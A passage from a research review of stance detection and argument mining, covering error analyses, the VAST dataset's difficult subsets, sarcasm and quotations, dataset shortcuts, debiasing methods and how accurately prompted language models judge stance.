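The team tested the program on 822 claims about consequences from Debatepedia, a website that collected arguments for and against policies. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.73, about the same as a BERT model trained on labelled claims (0.74) and better than adding up the sentiment of the words (0.65). The test set was fairly clean because the researchers had dropped about a fifth of the original claims, those that crowd workers labelled differently from the website when they saw them outside their debates.

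The program found all three parts of the chain in only 23% of the claims about consequences, and it scored 0.74 on those. In 40% it found too little and added up sentiment instead, which still scored 0.68. The complete chain, the part that resembles reasoning, therefore scored only about six points higher than adding up sentiment. The program did best (0.84) where it found the target and a verb or adjective but no object, as in "Holocaust denial is discriminatory".

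The researchers' error analysis shows where the chain breaks.

| Claim | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| "Privatizing social security helps the poor" | "Poor" has negative sentiment, so helping the poor counts as a bad effect |
| Reforestation can help solve global warming | The list treats "solve" as good for its object, so solving a bad thing counts as bad |
| "Standardized tests ensure students learn essential information" | The topic is the No Child Left Behind Act, and the program finds no link between the tests and the law |

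Such errors matter because the signs are multiplied, so one wrong sign reverses the result. If each of the five signs is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the final stance is right only 66% of the time. Some of those correct answers come from two errors that cancel out.

Large language models don't depend on word lists like these, so they should avoid most of the errors in the table. Using them still requires judging which consequences are good. Kobbe and colleagues cite a claim that cloning will involve creating children for predetermined roles. People can label this claim differently because their ethical judgments differ. The word lists also contained such judgments, and they weren't neutral. One list gave the word "Palestinian" a negative sentiment.

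Multiplying out a chain correctly can also give the wrong stance. The claim "Danger of public accepting holocaust denial should be fought by logic" opposes criminalising Holocaust denial, because it offers another remedy. But the claim and the topic of criminalisation are both hostile to Holocaust denial, which suggests that the claim supports the topic. This pattern matters particularly for free speech, because many of its defenders dislike the speech they want to permit.

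A researcher interested in values could also use the object of the chain directly, since it is often closer to the value than the policy is. In "Insurance mandates violate the rights of employers", the conclusion is about insurance, but the object is employers' rights, and the argument works only if those rights matter.

### VAST and its difficult subsets

VAST lets researchers measure some of these difficulties separately. According to *Zero-Shot Stance Detection*, the dataset's comments come from a debate section of *The New York Times*. Software extracted topics from them, and crowd workers then corrected the topics, added their own and labelled the stance, with three workers for each pair of comment and topic. The dataset has 5,634 topics, with a median of four per comment. The test set has 3,006 examples, and most of its topics never appear in the training data.

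Comments have several topics, so the same text can support one and oppose another. One commenter asks why customers should help out restaurant owners and mentions paying staff a living wage. This comment supports "living wage" and opposes "restaurant owners".

The dataset's creators marked five overlapping subsets of the test data. *Relative Counterfactual Contrastive Learning for Mitigating Pretrained Stance Bias in Stance Detection* (2024) gives the accuracy of six models on each subset, and the table below includes five of those models. BERT-joint and TGA-Net are from the original 2020 paper, BS-RGCN is from *Exploiting Sentiment and Common Sense for Zero-shot Stance Detection* (2022), and the last column is the 2024 paper's own model.

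| Subset | BERT-joint | TGA-Net | CKE-Net | BS-RGCN | 2024 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic not mentioned | 60.0 | 62.3 | 62.5 | 62.1 | 64.7 |
| Several topics | 61.0 | 62.4 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 66.3 |
| Opposite stances | 54.1 | 54.7 | 55.3 | 55.6 | 59.0 |
| Quotations | 62.5 | 66.1 | 69.5 | 70.1 | 71.7 |
| Sarcasm | 58.7 | 63.7 | 68.2 | 71.7 | 73.8 |

Accuracy on sarcastic comments rose by 15 points in four years, while accuracy on unmentioned topics rose by less than five. The subsets aren't comparable, so this difference doesn't show that implicit stance is harder than sarcasm. The subset with unmentioned topics contains only "pro" and "con" examples, while the definitions of the sarcasm and quotation subsets don't exclude neutral ones. Neutral examples are easy in VAST because most of them pair a comment with a random topic.

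Garg and Caragea report that, on new topics, BERT's F1 was 85.3 on neutral examples but only 54.6 on "pro" and 58.4 on "con". TGA-Net's scores were nearly the same. By comparison, 60% to 62% on unmentioned topics looks normal. These models had trouble telling support from opposition whether or not the comment named the topic.

Scores are lowest on the subset of comments that support one topic and oppose another. A target-oblivious model that answers "support" for both topics, or "oppose" for both, will get one of the two right and score 50%. The models of 2020 to 2022 scored only four to six points higher than that.

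Overall scores on VAST have since improved. Hanley and Durumeric (2023), in *TATA*, reached a macro-F1 of 0.77 on new topics by training one part of their model on a wide range of news topics and another on paraphrased VAST comments. In Garg and Caragea's test, GPT-3.5 scored 68.4 on "pro" and 63.2 on "con" without training on the dataset, better than nearly all the trained models they compared it with. It compared less well on neutral examples, where it scored 81.9. These overall figures don't show whether the gains extend to sarcasm or to topics the text doesn't mention.

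### Sarcasm

A sarcastic author usually praises something to criticise it. An invented example is "What a relief that the council has banned that novel. Teenagers were starting to read." Read literally, the text praises (+1) a ban that restricts free speech (−1). The product is −1, so the text is "against" the value proposition "people should be free to speak their minds". Sarcasm adds another factor of −1, which changes the answer to "for".

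Reversing the literal stance of a sarcastic text isn't always right, however. Someone who writes "Sure, free speech is sacred, until somebody criticises your church" is mocking hypocrisy, and probably does value free speech. A judge has to work out what the author is mocking as well as detect the sarcasm.

The words of a text often aren't enough to determine its stance. *Stance Reasoner* gives the example of a tweet, tagged #feminist, that complains that women who spend too long out of the kitchen become opinionated. Taken literally, the tweet opposes the feminist movement, but if a feminist wrote it as a parody of a misogynist, it supports the movement. The researchers suggest that models should be able to return several interpretations, each with its reasoning, instead of one label.

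How much the speaker's identity matters can depend on the target. Another tweet from the 2016 data reads "Do you Progressives know how dangerously close you are to suppressing free speech?" and ends with the hashtag #readyforhillary. The gold label is "favor" for Hillary Clinton, but BERTweet and GPT-3.5 both answered "against". The hashtag could be sincere, or it could be meant to reach and annoy Clinton's supporters. Either way, the tweeter seems to support free speech, so the stance on that value would be easier to judge than the stance on Clinton.

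A program's measured accuracy on sarcasm also depends on whether the writers' or the readers' labels are treated as correct. iSarcasmEval, a 2022 SemEval competition, used texts that their writers had marked as sarcastic or not. Most other datasets rely on readers, who miss some intended sarcasm and see some that isn't there. Suppose a collection contains 100 posts that were meant sarcastically, and readers recognise 60 of these but also mark 40 sincere posts as sarcastic. A program that matched the writers' labels perfectly would then have an F1 of only 0.60 against the readers' labels.

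The right kind of label depends on the purpose of the study. Researchers studying what bloggers believe need the authors' intentions, and those studying what a corpus conveys to its audience need the readers' interpretations, including their mistakes. The stance labels in VAST and the 2016 competition came from readers, so a judge that does well on them matches those readers' interpretations well.

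Song, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding*, cite a study in which GPT-4 was roughly as good as people at judging sentiment, emotional intensity and political stance, but worse at detecting sarcasm. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so later models may well have closed the gap. Detecting sarcasm is also a different task from judging the stance of a sarcastic text. A model can get the stance right from the text's topic and vocabulary without noticing the sarcasm, or notice the sarcasm but misjudge its target.

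The VAST subset measures the second task directly, and the 2024 model still got about a quarter of the examples wrong. The 2026 test on Chinese conversations gives indirect but more encouraging evidence. A model that misreads sarcasm should usually confuse "favor" with "against", and GPT-5.6 rarely did so in that test. Unless the conversations contained very little sarcasm, the model can't have taken much of it literally, though it could still have labelled some sarcastic posts "neutral".

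Researchers have also built the possibility of irony into their prompts. *Zero-shot Tweet-Level Stance Detection Enhanced by External Knowledge and Reflective Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* has a model argue for a given stance before judging it. One of its examples is a post about sewage discharge that calls industrial waste "wonderful elements". The model works in three steps:

1. It writes three explanations of why the post might be in favour of sewage discharge, whether or not they are plausible.
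2. It reviews them and rejects the stance as unreasonable, because the post's mention of "fish friends" and a ridiculous comparison with the Ganges point to irony.
3. It works out how the post would have to change for "favor" to be the right label.

This procedure is sensible because it has the model consider the literal reading and then look for evidence against it. But one worked example can't show how often the procedure detects irony, or how often it mistakes sincere posts for ironic ones.

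Training a model to detect sarcasm before training it on stance might also help. Two results are consistent with this, but neither isolates the effect of sarcasm training. In one, BS-RGCN, which received extra information about sentiment, beat CKE-Net by 3.5 points on sarcastic comments in VAST, and its developers credit the sentiment information. BS-RGCN did slightly worse than CKE-Net on unmentioned topics, so the gain was not simply due to a better model overall.

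In the other result, *Stance Reasoner*'s prompt scored 72.6 on the 2016 tweets, compared with 68.4 for a prompt whose examples were all explicit and straightforward. Only one of the better prompt's six examples was sarcastic. The others included a rhetorical question and several implicit stances, and any of these differences could explain the gain. A clean test would train the same model with and without the sarcasm step and also check its errors on sincere texts, because a model trained to detect sarcasm may misread sincere praise as criticism.

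### Quotations

When a text quotes someone, the judge has to decide whether the author agrees with the quote. The line in this invented example opposes free speech, but not all of the texts that contain it do.

| Use of the line "A free press is a luxury" | Author's stance on free speech |
|---|---|
| "As the minister rightly put it, 'A free press is a luxury.'" | Against |
| "'A free press is a luxury,' says the minister whose expenses it exposed." | For |
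| "'A free press is a luxury,' the minister told the committee on Tuesday." | Neither |

In the 2016 data, annotators generally seem to have treated posting a quotation as agreeing with it. A copy of the dataset on Hugging Face includes the verse "Blessed are the peacemakers, for they shall be called children of God". Its label is "against" atheism, although the verse is about peace.

The same convention works in the other direction. In another extract on Hugging Face, a retweet of the line "A belief in a cruel god makes a cruel man", credited to Thomas Paine, is labelled in favour of atheism. Paine attacked organised religion but believed in God, so the label would be wrong about him, though it may well be right about the person who retweeted the line.

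Liu and colleagues treat such cases as a separate way of expressing a stance, in which the author aligns with the person quoted and so takes on that person's views. In one of their examples, an author quotes Mother Teresa's remark that love means being willing to give until it hurts, and the label is "against" abortion. Reaching that label requires knowing that she opposed abortion and assuming that people who quote her on love agree with her about abortion. That assumption is reasonable for tweets that researchers collected with hashtags about abortion, but it would be a poor one for a charity's fundraising letters.

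*MSME* (2025) divides the judgment among several prompted "experts", one of which looks only at rhetorical devices. A final prompt weighs their analyses and picks the label. One example is a tweet quoting the biblical line "He who exalts himself shall be humbled". According to one analysis, the text neither supports nor criticises atheism, while according to another, using Scripture aligns the author with theism. Both are correct, because the first describes the words and the second describes the act of posting them. The researcher therefore has to decide which one the score should measure.

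VAST provides the clearest measurement of errors on texts with quotations, and its best model on those texts was wrong 28% of the time. The quotations may not have caused all of those errors, since a comment that contains one can be difficult for other reasons. But a quotation can repeat the view the writer is attacking, which can mislead a judge that relies on vocabulary.

A pipeline's design can make this worse. Ye and colleagues' method first splits a text into self-contained statements, which could easily separate a quoted opinion from its speaker. Friedman and colleagues' extractor avoids this by recording who holds each theme. The judge can then count only the author's own views, provided the record is correct.

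### Role-play and irony in model output

Language models often write in a voice the user has asked for. A model asked for a monologue by a censor in a historical novel may write a persuasive case for burning books. A judge that sees only the monologue would be right to label it "against" free speech, but the label describes the character's view. The same model might defend free speech if next asked for an essay on the subject.

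Satire is harder still to judge, because its literal meaning is often the opposite of its intended one. Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal* condemns the cruelty of English policy in Ireland by recommending that the poor sell their children as food. A model that imitated it well would produce text that literally supports what the essay condemns.

This concern about role-play follows from how the scores are built, not from a measured error rate. Suppose a model always writes what users ask for. If 100 users ask for a speech defending free speech and 100 ask for one opposing it, the average score is zero. If 50 ask for a defence and 150 ask for opposition, the average is −0.5, even though the model hasn't changed and every label is correct.

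When a prompt says "capitalism being good", a favourable answer may only show that the model followed instructions. Researchers can deal with this by controlling the wording of their prompts. Röttger and colleagues controlled theirs, so they could look separately at answers to neutrally worded issues, where a one-sided text is the model's own choice.

Researchers have no such control over logs of real conversations, so the judge should at least see the user's request along with the answer. It could then label three things separately: the stance the words express, who is speaking, and any stance the model takes outside that role, for example in a comment before or after the story. A researcher could measure how much role-play distorts a score by giving a model the same issue as a neutral question, as a request for a character's speech and as a request for satire, then having people label the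 answers both with and without seeing the request.

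## Shortcuts in datasets and failure on new data

The way texts are collected can give a classifier a shortcut. Suppose a team collects texts for and against the value proposition "people should be free to speak their minds", taking the supporting texts from a civil liberties group's newsletters and the opposing ones from parliamentary speeches about online safety. A classifier can then tell them apart by words like "donate" and "my honourable friend", which have nothing to do with free speech. If the team sets aside a random fifth of the texts for testing, the classifier will score high because the same words predict the same labels there. The problem only shows up when the classifier is given a parliamentary speech that defends free speech.

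### The word "not"

An early example comes from argument mining. Niven and Kao (2019) studied a test that gives a program a claim, a reason and two possible warrants, in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*. A warrant is the usually unstated assumption that connects a reason to a claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. With the wrong warrant, the same reason supports the opposite claim.

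In the best of 20 runs, BERT chose the right warrant 77% of the time, while people without training averaged 80%. Niven and Kao doubted that BERT had understood the arguments, because nobody had given it the background knowledge that the items require. They therefore looked for words that give the answer away, using two measures:

- Coverage is the share of items in which a word appears in only one of the two warrants.
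- Productivity is the share of those items in which the warrant with the word is the right one.

For "not", coverage was 64% and productivity 61%. This is a weak shortcut by itself, since choosing the warrant with "not" and guessing on the remaining items would be right about 57% of the time (0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5). But other common words, such as "is", "do" and "are", also carried some signal, and BERT could combine them. Its best run still reached 71% when it was given only the warrants, without the claim and reason that make up the rest of the argument.

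Niven and Kao then built a balanced version of the test. For each item, they added a copy with the claim negated, which makes the other warrant the right one, so every word in the warrants appears equally often in right and wrong answers. BERT, trained on the original items, averaged 50% on this version and never exceeded 53%.

The cues probably came from the way people wrote the items. Each argument needed two opposed warrants, and the easiest way to write the second is to add or remove a "not" in the first. The paper that introduced the task, *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), came close to discovering the problem. Its neural models did no better than guessing after the researchers added reversed items to the training data, and the paper concluded that nobody could solve the task just by looking at words. BERT later solved much of the task that way because the test set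 was still unbalanced.

### Seventeen datasets for finding arguments

Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025), in *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, looked for the same weakness in 17 English datasets, which they selected after reviewing 52 papers with datasets. The sentences came from sources such as student essays, medical abstracts, presidential debates and tweets. Their task was to separate sentences that contain an argument from sentences that don't. They drew 850 sentences of each kind from each dataset and used 60% of them for training.

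The team compared four encoders, which are small language models that turn a text into numbers for a classifier. BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT are standard models, while WRAP had extra training meant to help it recognise arguments on any topic. The team trained each model on one dataset at a time and then tested it on all 17.

The best model for each dataset averaged a macro-F1 of 0.79 when its training and test sentences came from the same dataset. When models were tested on other datasets, 97% of the scores fell below that average, 62% fell below 0.65, and 8% fell below 0.5, which is roughly what guessing would achieve. The 97% overstates the drop in performance, because some datasets are hard and eight of the 17 same-dataset scores are also below 0.79. The 62% is better evidence of a drop, since the lowest same-dataset score was 0.65.

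Some models did work on new data. BERT trained on scientific papers about sustainable development scored 0.82 on medical abstracts, which are a similar kind of text. A model trained on online debates about vaccination scored 0.79 on Wikipedia articles, so models can sometimes work across genres too.

To find out what the models had learned, Feger and colleagues deleted function words, punctuation, and discourse markers such as "because" and "therefore", which removed about half the words. For example, "They should increase more routes to make people transport more easily" became "increase routes people transport easily". A model that recognises arguments by their structure should do much worse on the remaining text. But RoBERTa's average over all pairs of datasets stayed at 0.57, and the averages for BERT and DistilBERT fell by at most 0.02. WRAP fell from 0.61 to 0.56 and no longer had the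 highest average.

Those averages were already close to guessing, so they could not fall much further. The same-dataset scores are better evidence because they started high. The table gives the best score among the four models for six of the datasets.

| Source of the sentences | Same dataset | Same dataset, half the words deleted | Trained on the other 16 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical abstracts | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
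| Comparisons of products and software | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Mixed sources on eight topics | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Persuasive essays | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Wikipedia talk pages | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Online debates, labelled by keyword | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

For most of these datasets, topic words alone were nearly enough to predict the label. This can happen when sentences with and without arguments cover different topics. In the last dataset, the labels instead come from the five markers "so", "if", "but", "first" and "I agree that". A model can score 0.96 by spotting them, but without them it does little better than guessing. Models trained on this dataset never scored above 0.63 on any other.

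Shortcuts can't explain all of the failures, because the datasets also define arguments differently. Some count any claim, while others require evidence or reasoning. A model that had learned one definition perfectly would still lose points under another. The study doesn't test whether models can tell which side an argument is on, and it includes no large generative models. Small stance classifiers probably have similar problems, but these figures don't measure how serious they are.

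### Stance on new topics and new websites

The results for stance are more encouraging when only the topic changes. *Detecting Dissonant Stance in Social Media* (Varadarajan, Soni and colleagues, 2022) used 34 topics from the debating website Kialo, with 700 pairs of claims for each. Its models classified the claims in each pair as taking the same side, opposite sides or neither. RoBERTa scored 0.72 when it was trained on 33 topics and tested on the one left out, and 0.65 when it was trained on the tested topic alone. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the other topics supplied over 30 times as much training data, but it still shows that a classifier can learn something about agreement that carries over to new topics.

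RoBERTa did much worse on text from another website, scoring 0.42 on pairs of phrases taken from the same tweet, when guessing would score about 0.33. The test had only 57 pairs, so the score is imprecise, but most of the drop was in the "neither" class, where F1 was 0.21, compared with 0.76 on Kialo. The researchers had created Kialo's "neither" pairs by randomly combining claims from the same debate, so the model may have learned to spot claims that don't belong together. That would help less with tweets, because two phrases from one tweet usually belong together, whether or not they agree.

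*StanceEval 2026* (Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which the training and test data were both tweets but had different targets. The training tweets were in Arabic and covered subjects such as COVID-19 vaccines and digital transformation. The test tweets were about women driving, electric cars and a three-term school year. Systems were scored by F1 averaged over "favor" and "against". The organisers' seven trained encoders scored between 0.54 and 0.72, and three language models given only instructions scored between 0.66 and 0.75. The best competition entries reached 0.90 on women driving and 0.94 on the other two targets, so a well-built system can handle a new target.

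The entries scored higher on the unrelated targets than on women driving, even though the training data for women driving included tweets about women's empowerment. Albalawi and colleagues suggest that this is because 70% of the tweets about the school year opposed it, often bluntly, while the tweets about women driving were evenly split and often sarcastic or conditional. They say their baselines show the same pattern, but six of the ten in their table did better on women driving. I wouldn't generalize from this about whether training on a related topic helps.

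### Remedies for trained classifiers

One remedy is to estimate how much of a prediction comes from the text alone and subtract it. Yuan, Zhao and Qin (2022), in *Debiasing Stance Detection Models with Counterfactual Reasoning and Adversarial Bias Learning*, did this for the 2016 competition data. They begin with a tweet that mocks Hillary Clinton's claim to be transparent. BERT labels it "against" whether the target is Clinton, the feminist movement or atheism. Their system includes a second classifier that sees only the text, and in outline it computes

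corrected score = score from text and target − score from text alone

Suppose the target is atheism and the full system gives the Clinton tweet 2.0 for "against" and 1.6 for "neither". If the text-only classifier gives 1.5 and 0.4, subtracting these leaves corrected scores of 0.5 and 1.2, and the answer changes from "against" to "neither", which is correct.

Subtraction could also remove useful information, since the words of a tweet matter to its stance. Yuan and colleagues therefore added adversarial training. They trained the text-only classifier to predict stance while making it bad at deciding whether the text mentions the target and whether it takes any position on it. The classifier should then capture mostly shortcuts, so that subtracting its score removes less useful information.

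| Test set | BERT, text only | BERT, text and target | With subtraction | With subtraction and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 2016 tweets | 67.8 | 69.2 | 71.0 | 71.5 |
| Tweets with rarer cues | 50.8 | 51.7 | 65.7 | 64.4 |
| Donald Trump, a new target | 11.4 | 28.1 | 37.2 | 40.8 |
| Replaced targets | 32.0 | 47.1 | 54.6 | 56.9 |
| Negated targets | 17.6 | 17.4 | 18.6 | 18.0 |

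The full method gained only about two points on the original test but almost 13 on Trump. Most of the gain comes from subtraction, and adversarial training adds a few points on new and replaced targets. But 40.8 is still a poor score, and neither technique helps with negated targets. The method also does nothing to stop a classifier from guessing each target's most common stance.

Counterfactual training data address the problem earlier, by adding examples in which the same words go with a different label. Liu and colleagues improved a small classifier this way by adding extra targets, and the negated mergers in tWT–WT are also counterfactual examples. But such data can create new shortcuts. Niven and Kao found that BERT did better than chance on their balanced test when its training data also contained the negated claims. They attribute this to combinations of words in the claim and the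 warrant, not to understanding.

Training on several datasets together gives smaller gains. When Feger and colleagues trained each encoder on 16 datasets and tested it on the seventeenth, average scores rose from 0.56–0.61 to 0.63–0.66. Some of that gain may come from having about 16 times as many training sentences. Deleting function words now lowered BERT's and RoBERTa's scores by 0.03, slightly more than before, which suggests that the models had begun to use sentence structure a little.

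Joint training at least seems to do little harm. Savingy and Yun (2025), in *AMELIA*, combined 19 argument mining datasets and found that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters performed well across the tasks without degradation. The model had trained on those tasks, so the result doesn't show that it would perform well on data from a new source.

### What a prompted model escapes

A language model that receives only instructions should not rely on shortcuts specific to one dataset, unless it saw that dataset during its general training. In *ArgBench*, Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026) gave Meta's Llama 3.3 70B the warrant task without examples, and it scored 0.865, well above BERT's best run. Llama had no training items from which to learn a preference for "not". The test used the original items, though, so there is still no score for the balanced version.

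The October 2026 comparison by Li and colleagues found a similar pattern. On VAST, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 79.9 after training on the dataset, slightly higher than GPT-5.6 with only a prompt (78.1). On Chinese conversations about targets missing from the training data, the trained Qwen model scored 60.9 and GPT-5.6 scored 73.6. The small model may have done well on VAST partly because it learned the dataset's conventions, such as its randomly paired neutral examples. But GPT-5.6 is also a much stronger model, which probably matters more in conversations, where the stance often depends on earlier messages.

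Prompted models have other shortcuts from their general training. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection*, found that Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 tended to answer "favor" when the language was positive and "against" when it was negative. They measured this by how much recall varied between stance labels among texts with the same sentiment. Telling the models that sentiment was a misleading cue did not reliably help. On the 2016 tweets, this variation fell from 27.1 to 23.8 points for GPT-3.5 but rose from 17.8 to 19.2 for Llama 2.

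The team's remedy again uses counterfactual data. A language model rewrites each training text in two ways, once with different words and sentiment but the same stance, and once with just enough changes to reverse the stance. A small classifier trained on the original and rewritten texts then corrects the large model's answers. The team reports less bias and better accuracy, including on new targets. However, the method needs labelled training data, and one of the main reasons for prompting a model is to avoid needing such data.

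Writing style can also affect the label. In *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025) grouped posts by reading difficulty and compared how often models correctly labelled posts with the same gold label in each group. The average gap ranged from 0.07 for Llama 3 8B to 0.20 for Falcon 7B, with GPT-3.5 at 0.08. In the worst case, Mistral 7B was about 40 percentage points less likely to recognise opposition to marijuana in easy-to-read posts than in others.

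The gaps between African American English and standard American English were smaller, at 0.04 to 0.09. Much of this difference could be due to chance, because the data contained only 339 tweets in African American English, spread over three politicians. All five models in the study are small or old, so the figures may not apply to current ones. If current models behave similarly, a corpus of plainly written posts could get a different score from a corpus of essays that express the same views.

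Adding examples to a prompt can skew a model's answers even when instructions alone do not. Ajjour and colleagues asked models whether one argument was better or worse than another. Llama 3.3 70B answered "better" 49% of the time without examples and 76% of the time with four randomly chosen ones. Fine-tuning also makes a large model depend on its training data. Mistral's 22-billion-parameter model scored 0.64 at judging whether two arguments were similar after training on that task, but only 0.47 after training on the benchmark's other 45 tasks.

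### Checks for a value dataset

Before relying on a dataset of texts and value propositions, a researcher should train a small classifier on the texts with the propositions hidden. The accuracy of always guessing each proposition's most common label is also worth computing. In the 2016 data, both baselines score close to the BERT model that is given the text and the target. Li and Scarton showed that people can also identify some stances without the target, so a high text-only score isn't always a fault. But it means that a good result on the dataset is weak evidence that a judge connects the text to the value. This also applies to prompted judges, since a model that relies on sentiment can do well on a dataset where sentiment predicts the label.

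Balanced pairs remove both of these shortcuts. Here is an invented group of four items made from two texts and two propositions.

| Text | "Newspapers should be free to print offensive cartoons" | "Newspapers should not be free to print offensive cartoons" |
|---|---|---|
| "Let the paper print its offensive cartoon." | For | Against |
| "Stop the paper printing its offensive cartoon." | Against | For |

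A judge that sees only the text, or only the proposition, gets two of the four labels in a group right. Researchers can therefore count a group as correct only if all four labels are correct. That judge would then score zero, and a judge that guessed at random between "for" and "against" would get one group in 16 right on average. Some groups should also include an unrelated proposition, for which the answer is "neither". If a classifier will train on similar groups, the test items need different wording. Otherwise the classifier can learn that "stop" in the text and "not" in the proposition together mean "for", much as BERT did with negated claims.

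The last check is a test on another genre. The same annotators should label both genres with the same guidelines, because otherwise a drop in the score may only reflect a difference in definitions, as it could between the 17 argument datasets. The sample also has to be large enough. If a judge is right 70% of the time, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points with 57 items and about 4.5 with 400.

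## How accurate language models are as judges, and how they are biased

Given a good prompt, a recent large language model scores between about 70 and 93 out of 100 on public stance tests, depending on the target. Given a poor one, a slightly older model can score 32. Both figures come from Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Prompting and Multi-Agent Methods for LLM-based Stance Detection*. They ran 15 models on 14 subtasks: 13 sets of English tweets, each about one target, and VAST's comments on new topics. They compared five methods:

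- Plain prompting asks for the text's attitude to the target and lists the labels without defining them.
- Auto-CoT has the model reason step by step about some texts, groups the results by similarity, and puts one from each group into the prompt as an example.
- StSQA puts a single worked example into the prompt, with reasoning that a person has checked.
- COLA stages a debate in which the model plays three experts, then an advocate for each label, then a judge.
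- MPRF has the model follow four lines of reasoning, score and revise them, and take a weighted vote.

The table gives average F1 scores for six of the models and for all 15.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | All 15 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 54.0 | 45.5 | 60.7 | 67.9 | 66.3 | 76.5 | 61.7 |
| Auto-CoT | 77.0 | 73.8 | 79.8 | 72.5 | 64.6 (10 subtasks) | 80.9 | 73.7 |
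| StSQA | 72.8 | 63.8 | 77.4 | 76.7 | 78.6 | 83.3 | 73.6 |
| COLA | 67.7 | 62.5 | 72.4 | 72.3 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 68.9 |
| MPRF | 62.7 | 60.7 | 67.2 | 65.8 | 72.2 | 71.5 | 62.9 |

COLA and MPRF need at least seven calls to the model per text, yet for every model the better of the two scored below the better of Auto-CoT and StSQA, by 6.5 points on average. Part of the reason may be that a model assigned to argue for the wrong label can usually produce an argument. Debate did help in some cases, such as on tweets about three American politicians, where GPT-3.5 averaged 83.8 with COLA, 81.3 with Auto-CoT and 79.4 with StSQA.

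Dai and colleagues also conclude that gains from larger models flatten at around 32 billion parameters. Their evidence comes from one model family, Qwen2.5, whose Auto-CoT score rose from 68.6 at 7 billion parameters to 76.4 at 32 billion, then fell to 72.5 at 72 billion. Well over half of that fall comes from one target, atheism. Scores kept rising up to the largest model with plain prompting, but levelled off at 14 billion with StSQA. The plateau depends on the prompt and is weak evidence about newer models from other families.

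### How much the prompt matters

Averages over 14 subtasks hide much larger swings on single targets.

| Model and target | Plain | Auto-CoT | StSQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, atheism | 31.6 | 74.4 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, school closures | 21.9 | 66.7 | 69.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, atheism | 55.8 | 37.1 | 70.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Donald Trump | 82.5 | 43.9 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, atheism | 75.8 | 77.1 | 80.2 |
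| Gemini 3 Flash, abortion | 67.8 | 66.7 | 70.8 |

No prompt worked well for every model. On the atheism tweets, Auto-CoT greatly improved GPT-4o-mini's score but greatly lowered Qwen2.5 72B's. Plain prompting did particularly badly on VAST and the pandemic tweets, where "none" counts towards the score, perhaps because a bare list of labels does not define "none". The strongest model's scores varied least across prompts, which is a good reason to use a strong model even if a cheaper one matches it with the right prompt.

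Some of the swings may come from errors in extracting the labels rather than from how well a model reads. Dai and colleagues searched each answer for the words "FAVOR", "AGAINST" and "NONE". A model that writes out its reasoning can easily say "the author is not against Trump" before reaching its verdict, and a keyword search may then pick up the wrong word or find no clear label. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost almost 39 points on both Trump and Joe Biden with Auto-CoT but none on Bernie Sanders, whereas a failure to understand political tweets would probably have lowered all three scores. If a judge had precision and recall of 85% and the program couldn't read 65% of its answers, precision would stay the same, but recall would drop to about 30% and F1 to 44%, close to Claude's score on Trump. The paper doesn't break down these errors, so this explanation is a guess. Researchers can avoid the problem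 by making the model return its label in a separate field, and they should report how many answers the program couldn't read.

None of the 75 combinations of model and method scored above 72.0 on abortion, although several of them passed 90 on Trump. Better prompts and three years of better models barely raised the top score on abortion. When every approach reaches about the same top score, the gold labels are a likely cause, since a judge can't score well against doubtful labels.

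Extra prompting can also hurt on the texts that need the most inference. Niu and Zhang score each of their seven sources of difficulty from 0 to 4 and combine the scores into an index from 0 to 1:

difficulty = 0.65 × (mean score / 4) + 0.35 × (highest score / 4)

Because of the second term, a single severe problem counts heavily. A tweet with a 4 on one item and 0 on the other six scores 0.44, just under the 0.45 cutoff that Niu and Zhang set between easy and intermediate texts. Among texts that take a side, accuracy was 76% on easy ones, 61% on intermediate ones and 32% on those scoring above 0.70. GPT-4o-mini assigned the difficulty scores, but two models from other companies ranked a sample of 200 texts in much the same order.

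With a simple prompt, the model labeled 58.3% of 187 of the hardest tweets from 2016 correctly. Accuracy fell to 47.1% both with worked examples and with a debate between several copies of the model. A debate between cultural camps lowered it to 31.0%, because the model answered "favor" 105 times when only five tweets had that label. Adding Wikipedia articles made almost no difference. Niu and Zhang argue that many of these tweets lack the information a reader would need, so a prompt can only change which label the model defaults to.

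The models' choice of fallback label is systematic, so it can bias a value score. On easier tweets they tended to answer "against" too often. On the hardest tweets they fell back on "none", which mislabeled 68 of the 87 that opposed their target. A corpus of indirect criticism would therefore look more neutral than it is. In VAST, 87% of the hardest examples are neutral, so falling back on "none" raises the models' accuracy score there.

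### Newer models and the "none" class

Dai and colleagues' averages make the judges look better than they would if "none" always counted, because for nine of the 14 subtasks they average F1 over "favor" and "against" only. Albalawi and colleagues report F1 both with and without "none" for their Arabic competition. In one track, Qwen 2.5 scored 0.75 without it and 0.61 with it.

Current models show the same gap. In the October 2026 comparison by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.6 reached an F1 of 82.7 for "favor" and 79.5 for "against" on Chinese conversations, but only 58.7 for "neutral". The 2016 competition's measure, which averages only "favor" and "against", would give it 81.1, whereas the average of all three classes is 73.6. Claude Sonnet 5 scored lower on "favor" and "against" but higher on "neutral", at 64.0, and averaged 72.4. Claude could be more useful for a corpus in which most texts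 don't concern the value.

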